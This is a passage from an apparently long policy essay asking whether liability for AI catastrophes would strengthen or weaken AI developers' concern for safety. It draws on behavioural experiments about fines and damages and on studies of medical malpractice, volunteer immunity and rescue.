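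Some of the extra taking could be because a player who wants an equal split has to take more to make up for the penalty. Teixeira allowed for this by comparing rounds in which the player's starting money differed by exactly the size of the penalty, and players still took more when there was a penalty. They also thought taking a large sum was more acceptable with a penalty than without one.

A company that could go bankrupt faces something like Teixeira's fixed cost, since it pays the same for any catastrophe big enough to ruin it. If executives reacted as his players did, liability would lead them to release fewer dangerous models but do less to limit the damage from those they did release. The comparison is loose, because the players took small sums deliberately, while a developer would cause a catastrophe by accident.

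### When a weak sanction does worse than none

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, studied the change of frame directly. Their participants made decisions about industrial emissions, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each could gain by not cooperating. In two studies, people cooperated less under a weak sanction than under no sanction. The second study also found that sanctions led people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one.

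Tenbrunsel and Messick explain this in two steps. A sanction first signals that the decision is a business matter. People who see the decision that way then work out whether the penalty is worth avoiding, while those who see it as an ethical decision pay little attention to the penalty's size. A weak sanction therefore does the most damage, because it removes the ethical reason and puts very little in its place. A strong sanction also removes the ethical reason, but the penalty is large enough to make people comply. Their third study supported the idea that how people frame a decision determines whether they consider the strength of a sanction.

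Gneezy and Rustichini likewise expect that a large enough fine would have made the Haifa parents arrive on time. They mention American day-care centres that charge more for lateness and raise the charge with the delay. From casual observation, few parents there seem to be late. Gneezy and Rustichini had also found a comparable pattern with rewards. They paid people a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and promised some of them an extra 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The people promised 0.10 shekels did worse than every other group, including those offered nothing extra.

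Weak sanctions are not always worse than none. In the experiment by Kornhauser and colleagues, average performance was the same with no fine, a low fine and a proportionate one. Metcalf and colleagues saw improvement with both of their fines. Whether a weak sanction does worse than none seems to depend on whether people already had a norm and whether the sanction made them forget it.

It is unclear whether liability for an AI catastrophe would count as a weak sanction. A judgment that bankrupts a trillion-dollar company is about as severe as a financial penalty can be, but someone who has begun to calculate will ask how much of the penalty a precaution would avoid. In the example of the $20 trillion catastrophe, testing reduced the company's expected damages by much less than it cost in lost sales, so the sanction is weak for that decision. The same law may be a strong sanction for smaller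 accidents, which the company can pay for in full.

None of these experiments used a penalty that was both enormous and very unlikely. The parents in Haifa knew that somebody would notice if they were late and that they would pay at the end of the month. An executive might ignore a tiny chance of ruin, or she might respond with more alarm than its expected cost justifies, in which case the law would work as a strong sanction.

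### Chief executives under threat of a fine

Fehr and List (2004), in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, tested whether people who run companies have little conscience to crowd out. Their subjects were 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills, most of them recruited at an industry conference, and 126 university students.

The participants played in anonymous pairs. Each player started with ten tokens, worth $2 each for the executives and 20 cents for the students. The sender passed on as many tokens as he liked, and the experimenters tripled them. The sender also stated how many tokens he wanted back, but the receiver could return any number or none. The game had two versions, and in one of them the sender could also threaten a fine of four tokens if the receiver returned less than he had asked for. The fine did not go to the sender.

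| Share of the tripled tokens returned | Chief executives | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Fine not available | 44% | 32% |
| Fine available, but sender did not threaten it | 61% | 53% |
| Sender threatened the fine | 33% | 35% |

The executives were more generous than the students. They sent more tokens and returned more for any given amount received. Results were best when a sender could have threatened a fine but chose not to. Fehr and List attribute this to reciprocity, saying receivers took the restraint as a sign of trust and repaid it, but took the threat as a sign of hostility. Most senders still threatened the fine, including 23 of the 38 executives in that role. Those 23 ended up with an average of 10 tokens, compared with 16.5 for the executives who refrained.

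Fehr and List conclude that threats backfire with both executives and students, but the strength of the evidence depends on the comparison. Receivers returned much less when threatened with a fine than when the sender could have threatened one but chose not to. A new liability law is closer to a move from no available fine to a threatened one, and the evidence for that comparison is weaker. Executives returned about 1.5 to 1.8 tokens less under threat than when no fine was available, after receiving the same amount, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. Students showed no clear change. The threat was also weak, because a purely selfish receiver would never return more than four tokens to avoid a four-token fine.

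Of the participants in these experiments, the coffee-mill executives are the most like the people who run AI companies, and their results give some support to the worry about crowding out. They had more goodwill than the students and appear to have lost more of it. But the threat came from the same person who had just trusted them with money. A law that makes every developer liable does not single anyone out, so an executive has less reason to take it as a personal insult. The potential victims of an AI catastrophe are also strangers, so the executive has no favour from them to return.

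Legislators might be able to reproduce Fehr and List's best case by drafting a liability law, making clear that they could pass it, and holding it back as long as developers kept their promises. This would work as it did in the game only if executives believed that the legislators trusted them. Executives might instead suspect that lobbying or deadlock was holding up the law, and then they would not be grateful for the restraint.

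These effects can also be hard to repeat. In a related 2006 experiment, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found that people did less for a partner who controlled them by setting a minimum. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) repeated parts of that experiment three times with 364 students. Its results largely conflicted with the original, and the hidden costs of control were mostly small. Nobody appears to have repeated the coffee-mill experiment with other executives, and its key comparison depends on 23 pairs who played under threat.

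### How often incentives backfire

Writers on crowding out often cite these experiments together with Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's 1997 survey on the Swiss nuclear waste repository. But that survey tested an offer of compensation, not a penalty. Residents might refuse compensation because it feels like a bribe, but executives would hardly see damages that way. The size of the Swiss effect is therefore a poor guide to the effect of liability.

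In 2012 the economists Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments on incentives and social motives. They found that incentives sometimes crowded out social motives and sometimes crowded them in, though crowding in seemed less common. Their definition of crowding out includes incentives that improved behaviour, but by less than one would expect if people were purely selfish, so the finding does not mean that most incentives made behaviour worse. The review covers rewards as well as penalties.

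Even for penalties, such a count probably overstates how often they backfire. Many researchers run these experiments because they hope to find crowding out, and they choose situations where a norm is strong and the incentive small. Journal editors are also more interested in a fine that makes people come late than in one that makes them come on time. The experiments show that a penalty can backfire, but the proportion in which it does so is weak evidence of how likely a liability law is to backfire with AI developers.

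## Experiments on liability for harm to others

The Haifa fine went to the owner of the day-care centre, not to the teacher who had waited, whereas damages go to the person harmed. Damages might therefore weaken a norm more than a fine does, because someone who has compensated the victim may feel there is nothing left to regret. The generous participants in the experiment by Kornhauser and colleagues may have felt this way. But owing damages might also remind people that they have harmed someone.

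Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020), in *Fines versus Damages*, compared fines with damages in an experiment. They paired 154 people who could cause an accident with 154 who could only suffer one, nearly all of them students. An accident cost the victim 300 points, worth 6 euros. The potential injurers could spend up to 240 points on care, which lowered the probability of an accident from 100 percent to as little as 20 percent. After an accident, some injurers owed nothing, some paid the victim 270 points in damages, and some paid a 270-point fine that went to charity.

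Injurers spent an average of 49 points on care when they would owe nothing, 99 when they faced the fine and 125 when they faced damages. Someone who cared only about their own expected earnings would have spent 0, 45 and 45 in those cases. Participants also rated damages as much more morally appropriate than a fine.

The advantage of damages over fines may be narrow. The fine went to charity, so an accident did some good, and injurers may have been less anxious to prevent one. In the version published in 2024, which reports several experiments, Baumann and colleagues find that fines lead to less care than damages when the revenue serves a social purpose. They also cite one experiment in which it made no significant difference whether the victim received the payment, and another in which a fine seemed to deter lying better than compensation did. For AI developers, though, the comparison between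 damages and no payment matters more, and in that comparison damages more than doubled spending on care.

Each injurer played under two of the three rules in succession. In Haifa, lateness stayed high after the fine ended. In this experiment, injurers who owed nothing after first facing damages or a fine did not differ significantly in care from those who owed nothing from the start. This is mildly reassuring about harms that a developer does not expect to pay for. But these injurers had made only one decision under the earlier rule, while the Haifa parents took weeks to change their habits.

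### Half-enforced liability

The social-concern weight of 0.28 comes from an experiment by Deffains and colleagues, which is the most direct laboratory evidence that liability can strengthen concern for others. In the experiment, 196 people in Québec and Strasbourg played 20 rounds in anonymous groups of four, with new groups each round. In every round, each player chose between a harmless action and a harmful one. The harmful action earned the player an extra 8, 10, 14 or 16 units, determined by chance, and cost each of the other three players 4 units. The total harm was 12 units, so the group lost overall when the gain was 8 or 10 and benefited when it was 14 or 16.

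Some players faced no liability. Others had to compensate the victims under strict liability, which applied to every harmful action, or under negligence, which applied only when the harm exceeded the gain. The computer enforced each rule either every time or half the time. The table shows how often players chose the harmful action when it made the group worse off.

| Rule | Gain of 8 units | Gain of 10 units |
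|---|---|---|
| No liability | 88% | 97% |
| Negligence, enforced half the time | 54% | 75% |
| Strict liability, enforced half the time | 42% | 64% |
| Negligence, always enforced | 15% | 15% |
| Strict liability, always enforced | 10% | 18% |

The half-enforced rules are the most informative. A player who caused harm would pay 6 units on average, so the harmful action still brought an average profit of 2 or 4. Purely selfish players would have chosen it every time unless they were extremely risk-averse. But under strict liability, players chose the harmless action more than half the time when the gain from harm was 8.

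Damages had also made harm much less profitable, so not all of the drop in harmful choices came from a change in motives. The statistical model that Deffains and colleagues fitted to the choices roughly separates the two effects. If players had cared about others only as much as they did without liability, the model predicts that they would have chosen harm 53 percent of the time for a gain of 8 and 74 percent for a gain of 10. The actual rates under half-enforced strict liability were 42 and 64 percent. By this estimate, the prospect of paying damages accounts for most of the drop, and greater concern for others accounts for about 10 percentage points.

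Deffains and colleagues estimate the weight people place on social concern at 28 percent without liability, 37 percent under negligence and 50 percent under strict liability. A player with a weight of 50 percent would give up 50 cents to spare others a dollar of loss they would otherwise bear. A fuller model that allows for differences between individuals gives weights of about 25, 53 and 57 percent, and the difference between the two liability rules is no longer statistically significant. In some versions that use only about half of the rounds, the increase under negligence is not significant either. The evidence that liability increases concern for others is therefore firmer for strict liability than for negligence, but the experiment does not establish that strict liability increases it more.

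A higher weight also does not necessarily mean a stronger conscience. After each round, players could send one another points to express disapproval. Without liability, they knew only how many people had caused harm, whereas under liability they could see which of the anonymous players had to pay. Some players may have avoided causing harm because they did not want to be singled out. Others may have expected the rule to make everyone more considerate and acted the same way. Deffains and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these influences. All of them would make a developer more careful, but only some count as intrinsic motivation.

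The disapproval points also test Deffains and Fluet's prediction that strict liability removes the stigma of causing harm if it is always enforced. But players disapproved of those who had caused harm whether or not they had paid compensation, and even when the harmful action had benefited the group overall. A developer that fully compensated its victims might therefore still lose customers and recruits. Liability may, however, make people less likely to act on their disapproval. In an accident experiment by the law professor Mittlaender, it made victims less likely to retaliate, especially under strict liability.

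Some players even refused to cause harm when they would have profited after paying damages. When strict liability was always enforced, the harmful action gained them 14 and cost them 12 in damages, yet they declined it 17 percent of the time. Under negligence, where they would have owed nothing, they declined it only 6 percent of the time. Someone who regarded damages as a price would have taken the profit of 2. If executives felt the same reluctance, strict liability might make them delay or withhold some models that would do more good than harm.

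### Norms, blame and damages

A court that finds a company negligent states how the company should have behaved, blames it for falling short and orders it to pay. In *Unpacking Negligence Liability*, Eisenberg and Engel (2016) introduced these elements one at a time and found that each had its own effect.

Mark Geistfeld, a legal scholar, describes the experiment's stages in a review for the online journal Jotwell. One participant chose how much of a risky activity to carry on, and a passive partner bore any losses. At first the active participants knew only how the activity would affect both parties and which level would earn themselves the most, and 86 percent chose that level. When the researchers also announced the level that was best for both parties together, the share fell to 65 percent. Next, participants who exceeded that level and injured their partner faced a 50 percent chance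 of an audit and a formal statement of blame, and the share fell to 58 percent. When audited participants also had to compensate their partner, the share fell to 33 percent.

Adding damages therefore did not cancel the effects of the norm and the blame. Damages may still have weakened those effects, since the experiment does not show how far the share would have fallen with damages alone. Even so, the net effect was a large reduction in risk.

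Eisenberg and Engel found no sign that participants held back out of a moral reluctance to harm a bystander. The stated norm and the blame had an effect even when a computer replaced the victim. Geistfeld suspects that the design kept participants from seeing the choice as a moral one. They had to work through complicated profit and loss functions, and the only advice they received was how to earn the most, so they could easily have mistaken the choice for an ordinary investment decision. When a socially desirable level was announced, they may then have realized that it was more than that.

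If he is right, the law led people to see the decision as an ethical one instead of a business one, the opposite of what sanctions did in Tenbrunsel and Messick's study. The direction of liability's effect may depend on how people saw the decision beforehand. If a developer's executives already discuss releases in ethical terms, liability has less to add as an ethical reminder and is more likely to do harm by prompting them to calculate costs. A developer where sales targets have come to dominate release meetings is more like the participants in the first stage.

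There is better evidence from outside these games that laws influence what people consider acceptable. In *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) studied actions subject to a legal threshold. A threshold such as a speed limit is useful here because two drivers can behave almost identically and still be on opposite sides of it. In experiments with 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China, they found that laws can change social norms. The results fit a model in which people care what others infer about their character. In an earlier working paper, based on about 800 people in Britain and China, Lane and Nosenzo found that laws often have this effect but not always, and that its strength varies with the situation.

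These experiments measured norms, which are only one influence on behaviour, and the laws involved clearly separated legal from illegal conduct. Liability law usually does not, so the finding applies more readily to a statute that requires particular tests and makes a developer liable for skipping them.

People may also learn less from a penalty than theories of inference suppose. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) let some participants set sanctions and decide how closely to monitor others. Those who deliberately chose higher sanctions also monitored more closely. A higher sanction therefore meant that detection was more likely, but potential offenders did not infer this. If executives are similar, they may infer little from heavy damages about how seriously lawmakers regard a careless release, unless lawmakers tell them directly. However, AI companies have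 lawyers to work out what a statute implies, help that the participants lacked.

### Accidents that the injurer cannot pay for

The experiments described so far involve injurers who could afford what they owed. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013 working paper, published in a journal in 2014) modelled a firm that might cause an environmental disaster it could not afford. Students in Jena played the firm. They began with 40 units, and in each of up to ten rounds they could spend 1 unit to reduce the probability of an accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. An accident wiped out everything another participant had, which was 30 units in some sessions and 50 in others, so the injurer could cover the loss only in the 30-unit sessions.

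Participants paid for safety 50 percent of the time without liability, 66 percent under strict liability, and 70 percent under negligence, where an injurer who had paid for safety owed nothing. The difference between the two liability rules was not significant. Standard theory predicts that nobody would pay without liability and everybody would pay with it.

After allowing for mistaken or inconsistent choices, Angelova and colleagues estimated that about 41 percent of participants preferred to pay for safety when they were not liable. That share is high given how much care cost relative to the harm it prevented. Spending 1 unit saved the victim an expected 1.2 units in one version and 2 in the other. Under the formula for total weight on harm, a person would need a social-concern weight of at least 0.83 to find the first worthwhile, or 0.5 to find the second worthwhile. In Deffains and colleagues'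 game, by contrast, only 12 percent of choices were harmless when refraining from harm cost the player 8 units and spared the others 12, which requires a weight of at least 0.67. The sacrifice in real money was similar in both experiments, roughly 17 to 20 euro cents.

The difference could arise because the victims in Jena were passive and could lose everything, whereas the players in the other game could all harm one another and each lost only a little at a time. Whatever the reason, the social-concern weight evidently depends on the situation as well as the person, so 0.28 should not be taken as a typical level of concern for others, let alone as an estimate for AI executives.

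Liability mainly improved the behaviour of selfish participants. Those who described themselves as more selfish were less likely to pay for safety when they were not liable, but selfishness made no clear difference when they were. The least selfish took about as much care with liability as without it. This supports liability more than the result of Kornhauser and colleagues, who found that fines made generous participants less careful. However, participants described themselves in a questionnaire after the game, so their choices in the game may have influenced their answers.

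In the second half of the experiment, participants who were not liable took more care when the victim stood to lose 50 units rather than 30, but liable participants did not. Angelova and colleagues suggest that liability had crowded out participants' sensitivity to the size of the harm. This would be expected if people who owe damages think about what they might have to pay and forget what the victim might lose. Such a change would be serious in a developer whose model could cause harm many times larger than the developer's assets. But the evidence is weak, because the difference without liability was only just significant, did not appear in the first half, and was one of several comparisons.

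Bankruptcy in this experiment was also mild. Under strict liability, a selfish and risk-neutral participant would stop paying for safety only if their assets fell below 25 units, and everyone still playing had at least 35. Even when the victim lost 50 units, the injurer could pay for at least 70 percent of the harm, compared with 5 percent in the $20 trillion catastrophe example.

### From small games to a rare catastrophe

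In all these experiments, people took more care on average when they were liable. But most of the experiments had little chance of showing the opposite. In the half-enforced game, players expected to pay for half the harm, and their social-concern weight without liability was only 0.28, so the damages alone would have made them more careful even if liability had eliminated their concern for others. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, injurers had to pay for 90 percent of the harm.

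Crowding in, like crowding out, would matter most when damages cover little of the harm. In the example of eight weeks of testing, where the company expects to pay for 5 percent of the harm, the tests would be worth $253 million to it under liability if the weight stayed at 0.28. If liability raised the weight to 0.50, as strict liability did in the main estimate, they would be worth $420 million. Only $40 million of that would come from expected damages, so liability would encourage testing mainly by making the company care more about harm to others.

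Nobody knows whether the weight would rise in that way. The estimate of 0.50 comes from the half-enforced game, because an injurer who always pays leaves no uncompensated harm to care about. A rule that makes companies pay for only a twentieth of the harm might have the same effect, or it might seem merely symbolic. An experiment that varied the share from one half down to nearly zero could test whether the effect disappears and, if so, at what share.

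The share depends partly on juries. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 199 mock jurors divided fault for AI harm under different liability rules. Such research can help predict how much a developer would have to pay, but the participants were not deciding how careful to be.

Players in the half-enforced game also knew that the harmful action would hurt the others. Deffains and colleagues made the harm certain so that attitudes to risk and errors with probabilities would not affect the results. An executive who shortens the tests, however, probably hurts nobody. Eisenberg and Engel note that knowingly harming someone is morally different from exposing them to a risk, and people may more easily feel responsible for the first. The Jena experiment used accidents, but they were not very rare: a participant who never paid for safety had about a 23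 percent chance of causing one over five rounds. The tests in the example would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 4 in 100,000.

The harm was also tiny, since each victim in the half-enforced game lost 4 units, or about 10 euro cents, per harmful action. Executives would presumably feel more strongly about deaths than students do about 10 cents, so they may have stronger moral motives for liability to affect. But they also face a much greater temptation, and the choices of participants who gave up 20 cents to spare a stranger provide little indication of what people do when a delay costs their company $200 million.

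Participants in these games decided alone and paid any damages out of their own earnings. In a company, shareholders bear most of the cost, so the executives who decide on a release may feel the financial incentive less than the participants did. Executives might still be influenced by the message that careless releases are wrong. They might also come to treat safety as a legal expense, a habit the experiments could hardly produce because participants did not deal with lawyers or accountants.

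The participants had no mission, and this difference from AI developers is the hardest to judge. In the half-enforced game, players without liability chose the harmful action 88 or 97 percent of the time when it made the group worse off, so they had little restraint to lose and much room to improve. Some people join an AI company because they want to prevent disasters. They may learn nothing from liability about their duty to outsiders, but it could still give them a reason to see that duty as a matter for the lawyers. The less selfish participants in Jena resemble them more closely, and liability did not clearly change how much care those participants took. But they had made no promise and had not been hired for their principles. A closer test would ask people to commit publicly to protecting a stranger, let them act on that commitment for a while, and then introduce damages that covered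 only a small part of the harm.

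## Evidence from doctors, volunteers and rescuers

Doctors resemble the safety staff of an AI company more closely than students in laboratory experiments do. Doctors choose a profession with a duty of care, train for it for years, and work knowing that a patient may sue them. If liability weakens or strengthens a sense of duty, the effect should be visible in medicine.

### Surgeons and their report cards

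Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, used Pennsylvania's "report cards" on the quality of cardiac surgery to compare surgeons' professional motivation with their interest in profit. If surgeons cared only about profit, a report card would change their behaviour only by attracting or driving away patients. But surgeons could also learn from the cards how their performance compared with that of their colleagues. A surgeon knows how many of her patients have died, but she may not know how many would have died if her colleagues had operated on equally sick people. Kolstad found that surgeons responded four times as strongly to new information of this kind, unrelated to patient demand, as to profit incentives.

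That ratio depends on how much profit was at stake, so it does not show that conscience is generally four times as powerful as money. Some of the response may also have come from concern for reputation, because colleagues could read the cards too. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality report cards* (2012) cites two studies in which quality improved when report cards were public, and concludes that the cards work only when they are public. If surgeons had simply wanted to do better, private feedback should have helped as well. The same studies found that public cards affected which patients surgeons treated. A surgeon can improve her score by turning away the sickest patients, without operating any better.

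Even so, Kolstad's result suggests that skilled, well-paid professionals can have strong motives besides profit. If safety researchers are similar, crowding out those motives could do real harm, because the researchers have more of this motivation to lose than the players who chose the harmful action nine times out of ten. Report cards impose no damages, so the study cannot show how liability would affect these motives.

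### Patients who cannot sue

Some patients at US military hospitals can sue for malpractice and others cannot. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference in a 2019 study, which NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarises. Active-duty personnel treated by active-duty doctors on a base can sue neither the doctor nor the government. Military retirees and the dependents of active-duty personnel can sue over treatment in the same hospitals, and every patient can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital under contract with the military.

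Frakes and Gruber examined inpatient care between 2003 and 2013, using records covering nearly 12 million people. They compared active-duty patients treated on and off base, and used patients not on active duty to adjust for general differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients had to go to hospitals where they could sue. Both methods gave similar results. Patients who could not sue received about 5 percent less care, measured by spending, and 22 percent less diagnostic testing. They found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or return to hospital, but did not consider this conclusive.

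So doctors whom nobody could sue apparently still looked after their patients. Their conscience may have been enough, or military discipline may have taken the place of liability. The patients were also healthier than the general population, so poor care was less likely to kill them. Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to earn a salary, so they may gain less from ordering tests.

Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*, found that women who gave birth off base had notably better outcomes than those who gave birth on base, and received slightly more intensive care. A patient who moves off base because of a closure may therefore gain the right to sue and receive different care at the same time. Comparing her with patients who could always sue separates the two effects only if the change in care affects both groups equally.

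The study would also miss a general change in doctors' motives, because the same military doctors treat patients who can sue and patients who cannot. If years of practice under malpractice law had made them less concerned about all their patients, both groups would receive worse care and comparing them would not reveal the change.

### Caps on damages

The economist Zenon Zabinski and the law professor Bernard Black studied hospital safety in American states that capped the damages patients can recover for pain and suffering and other non-economic losses. Jotwell lists five states that adopted caps during the study period: Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. Zabinski and Black compared changes in safety there with changes in states that had not adopted caps. They measured safety by counting adverse events that good care can often prevent, such as a surgeon leaving an object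 inside a patient.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that certain non-fatal preventable adverse events became more common after caps on malpractice damages were introduced. Relias Media, a trade publisher, reports that Black's research found more injuries but no rise in mortality. Relias suggests that clinicians relax when they know the consequences are limited.

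An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law's ability to deter negligence*, found that safety declined both for errors that often lead to lawsuits and for errors that seldom do, such as central-line infections. Zabinski and Black took this as a sign that liability makes people more careful in general. If they are right, liability has the opposite spillover effect from the one crowding theory suggests. A developer that became more careful because of lawsuits over small accidents might also take more care to prevent catastrophes for which it could never pay.

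The states were not randomly assigned, so these states may have differed from the others in ways that affected safety. Hospitals may also have recorded injuries more openly once they had less to fear from lawsuits. Nor does the result rule out that malpractice law had already crowded out some of doctors' conscience. If it had, weakening the law would reduce their fear of being sued without restoring their conscience, and care would get worse. In Haifa, similarly, parents did not return to their old punctuality when the fine ended. Zabinski and Black's evidence is a good reason not to weaken an existing liability rule, but it supports introducing a new one less directly.

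### Why the studies disagree

Frakes and Jena (2016), however, in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, used records from a national survey of hospital discharges and found no decline in quality after states introduced caps. They also studied changes in the standard of care that doctors must meet under negligence law. Quality seemed to improve when the standard rose, but did not seem to get worse when it fell.

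This asymmetry is relevant to the worry that developers will stop feeling guilty as long as they meet a lax industry standard. Doctors apparently did not lower their standards when the law allowed them to. Perhaps their professional norms held, or they had learned better methods and saw no reason to abandon them. AI developers have no comparably settled body of good practice, so a legal standard might influence them more, whether it is strict or lax.

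*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between liability and quality. Only 5 of the 20 studies on mortality found even limited evidence of an association, and there was none for hospital readmissions or avoidable admissions. Another 12 studies used measures such as patient satisfaction and the kind of safety indicators that Zabinski and Black counted, and 5 of them found significant associations in some analyses. Mello and colleagues conclude that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

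The researchers may disagree partly because they measured different things. Many people who die in hospital would die however careful their doctors were, so a modest improvement in care could prevent injuries without visibly changing the death rate. That would explain why Zabinski and Black's findings differ from those of most mortality studies, but not why they differ from those of Frakes and Jena, who also used measures of quality modelled on those of the federal health research agency.

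*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review in the medical journal *JAMA*, gives more reasons for caution. Mello and colleagues combined studies of legal changes, some of them subtle, with studies that measured liability by insurance premiums or the number of claims, and this may have pushed the overall result towards no effect. The editorial also points out that bad care attracts lawsuits, so a hospital with many claims may have poor results even if those claims are making it more careful.

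Doctors' ignorance of the law could matter just as much. According to *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, they tend to understand it incompletely, and their beliefs about their legal risk do not match real differences in that risk. If doctors in a state with low caps fear lawsuits as much as doctors in a state without caps, comparing the states reveals little about the effects of that fear. A large AI company has lawyers to explain a new statute to its executives, but its engineers may understand the company's legal risk no better than doctors understand their own.

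### How two effects could cancel out

When liability makes no difference to patients' outcomes, it may have had no effect on doctors, or fear may have replaced some of their conscience. Under the formula for the total weight on harm, a little crowding out is enough to cancel the effect of fear. Suppose a doctor gives patients' losses half the weight of her own, a social-concern weight of 0.5, and expects to bear 10 percent of the cost of an injury. If liability lowers her social-concern weight to about 0.44, her total weight on harm is 0.1 + 0.44 × 0.9, or roughly 0.5 again. She takes as much care as before, so a researcher who counts deaths and readmissions would find no effect, even though her concern for patients has fallen by a ninth.

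More studies of this kind would not settle the matter, because they measure what doctors do, not why they do it. Even if care improved, it might have improved more had liability not crowded out some of doctors' conscience. The null results do place a rough limit on the net effect. If malpractice law had badly damaged doctors' conscience and put little fear of lawsuits in its place, patients who could sue should have had noticeably worse outcomes than those who could not, but Frakes and Gruber report no such pattern in their summary.

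### Defensive medicine

The extra tests in military hospitals are an example of defensive medicine, which *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* defines as treatment that doctors use to protect themselves against claims, without regard for improving the patient's health. Doctors can practice it by ordering unnecessary tests and procedures or by refusing to perform risky operations.

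On one reading, liability has led doctors to order scans to protect themselves in court rather than to find out what is wrong with the patient. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of American neurosurgeons, 72 percent said they ordered imaging solely for defensive purposes. The figures were 67 percent for laboratory tests and 66 percent for consultations with other doctors. The paper argues that such habits eventually become standard practice. Many patients with back pain now get an MRI scan where a doctor might once have relied on their medical history and a physical examination. Once the scan is customary, a doctor who skips it takes a greater legal risk, even if the patient does not need it.

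A competing explanation is that doctors who practice defensive medicine are responding to ordinary financial incentives. A scan costs the doctor very little, because the patient or a health insurer pays for it, and it may protect her from a lawsuit. She can care about her patients as much as before and still order the scan, provided she thinks it will do them little harm. Economists would expect the same from anyone who can protect themselves with other people's money.

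The military study gives this second reading some support. Doctors tested less when the patient could not sue, so they seem to have adjusted to the legal risk each patient posed. If they had forgotten what tests were for, they would probably have tested everybody. But a doctor might focus on avoiding a lawsuit with one patient and on providing good care with the next. If so, liability does change her decision frame, but not permanently.

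A survey of 282 doctors who had recently faced malpractice claims comes closer to measuring motives. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* reports that 45.4 percent said they had come to see patients as potential plaintiffs, 36.2 percent ordered more tests, and 21.6 percent avoided certain patients. Seeing patients as potential plaintiffs is almost exactly the change of frame that crowding theorists worry about. However, all these doctors had been through a claim, which is much harsher than practising under the general threat of one. Such surveys also rely on doctors' own accounts, and doctors who want weaker malpractice laws have some reason to exaggerate how the present laws affect their behaviour.

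Under both readings, an AI developer facing liability would test more, but its systems would not necessarily be safer. The safety team might spend much of its eight weeks on the lawyers' checklist. The military results suggest this can happen on a large scale, since the additional testing brought no clear benefit to patients. If the price reading is right, better incentives could fix the problem, for example if courts gave credit only for tests likely to reveal a danger. The damage would be harder to undo if liability has changed what staff think testing is for.

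Refusing risky work has different effects in surgery and AI development. A surgeon who turns away a difficult case may leave a patient without needed treatment. A developer that withholds a dangerous model also deprives its customers of something, but it protects everyone the model might have harmed.

### Who pays when a doctor loses

An insurer or employer pays malpractice damages for most doctors. Doctors also buy their own insurance less often than they used to, according to *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, so many of them no longer pay even the premium directly. In the formula, such a doctor's internalised share is close to zero. If it were 1 percent instead of 10, her weight would have to fall only from 0.5 to about 0.495 to cancel the effect of the damages.

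A malpractice claim affects the doctor mostly through the accusation, the time it takes and the worry. More than half of the 282 doctors who had faced claims reported significant psychological reactions. Malpractice research is therefore better evidence about how blame and legal scrutiny affect a professional than about the effect of having to pay. This somewhat weakens the view that defensive medicine is a response to price, at least if price means money, because a doctor may still order a scan to avoid two years of anxiety.

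An AI company is in a different position because it would pay damages out of its own assets until they ran out. The weak effects of malpractice law on doctors are therefore a poor reason to think that damages would not deter a company. The company's employees are more like the doctors. A safety engineer would not pay for a catastrophe, but lawyers might question her about her test results. She would still have less to fear than a doctor. A patient can sue a doctor by name, whereas many people contribute to a model and the victims would normally sue the company.

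### Volunteers

Volunteers are unpaid, so the risk of a lawsuit may be one of the larger drawbacks of helping. During the 1980s and 1990s, nearly every American state gave volunteers some immunity from liability, and Congress added the Volunteer Protection Act in 1997. Legislators wanted to keep fear of lawsuits from discouraging volunteers, worried about limits on liability insurance, and objected morally to making volunteers pay. *Letting Good Deeds Go Unpunished* (Horwitz and Mead, 2009) compared these laws with national surveys of giving and volunteering and found a large positive correlation between immunity and volunteering.

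People may volunteer more under immunity because it reduces their financial risk. They may also dislike having a gift of their time treated as a source of legal claims, which would be closer to crowding out. The surveys record whether people volunteered, but not why. The causation might even run the other way, if states where volunteering is popular are quicker to protect volunteers. Horwitz and Mead also measured how much people volunteered, not how careful they were, and immunity could bring in more volunteers while making each less cautious.

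For AI developers, the finding matters mainly for recruitment. People who could earn as much elsewhere might not want to work on safety if a mistake could cost them their savings. A statute that makes only the company pay would not create that fear, although some researchers might still leave if legal work took up most of their time.

A related kind of immunity seems to have achieved less. Good Samaritan laws, which all fifty states have, protect people who give clumsy help in an emergency. Waisman acknowledges in *Negligence, Responsibility, and the Clumsy Samaritan* that critics have long complained that these laws fail to encourage doctors or anyone else to step in. A person who signs up to coach a children's team has time to ask about lawsuits, whereas someone who sees a stranger collapse does not. Executives deciding on a release have weeks to think and a legal department to consult,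 so liability could more easily affect their decision than a bystander's.

### Rescue without a legal duty

Doctors owe a duty to their own patients, but the victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be strangers to the developer. Most US states do not require people to rescue strangers. When the law professor David Hyman published a study of the subject in 2006, only Vermont, Rhode Island and Minnesota had a general duty to do so, as he explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?*. Hyman spent more than four years searching for records of whether people had helped others in danger. According to the Illinois News Bureau, he found that ordinary Americans routinely rescue one another, contrary to the impression left by a few notorious cases in which bystanders did nothing.

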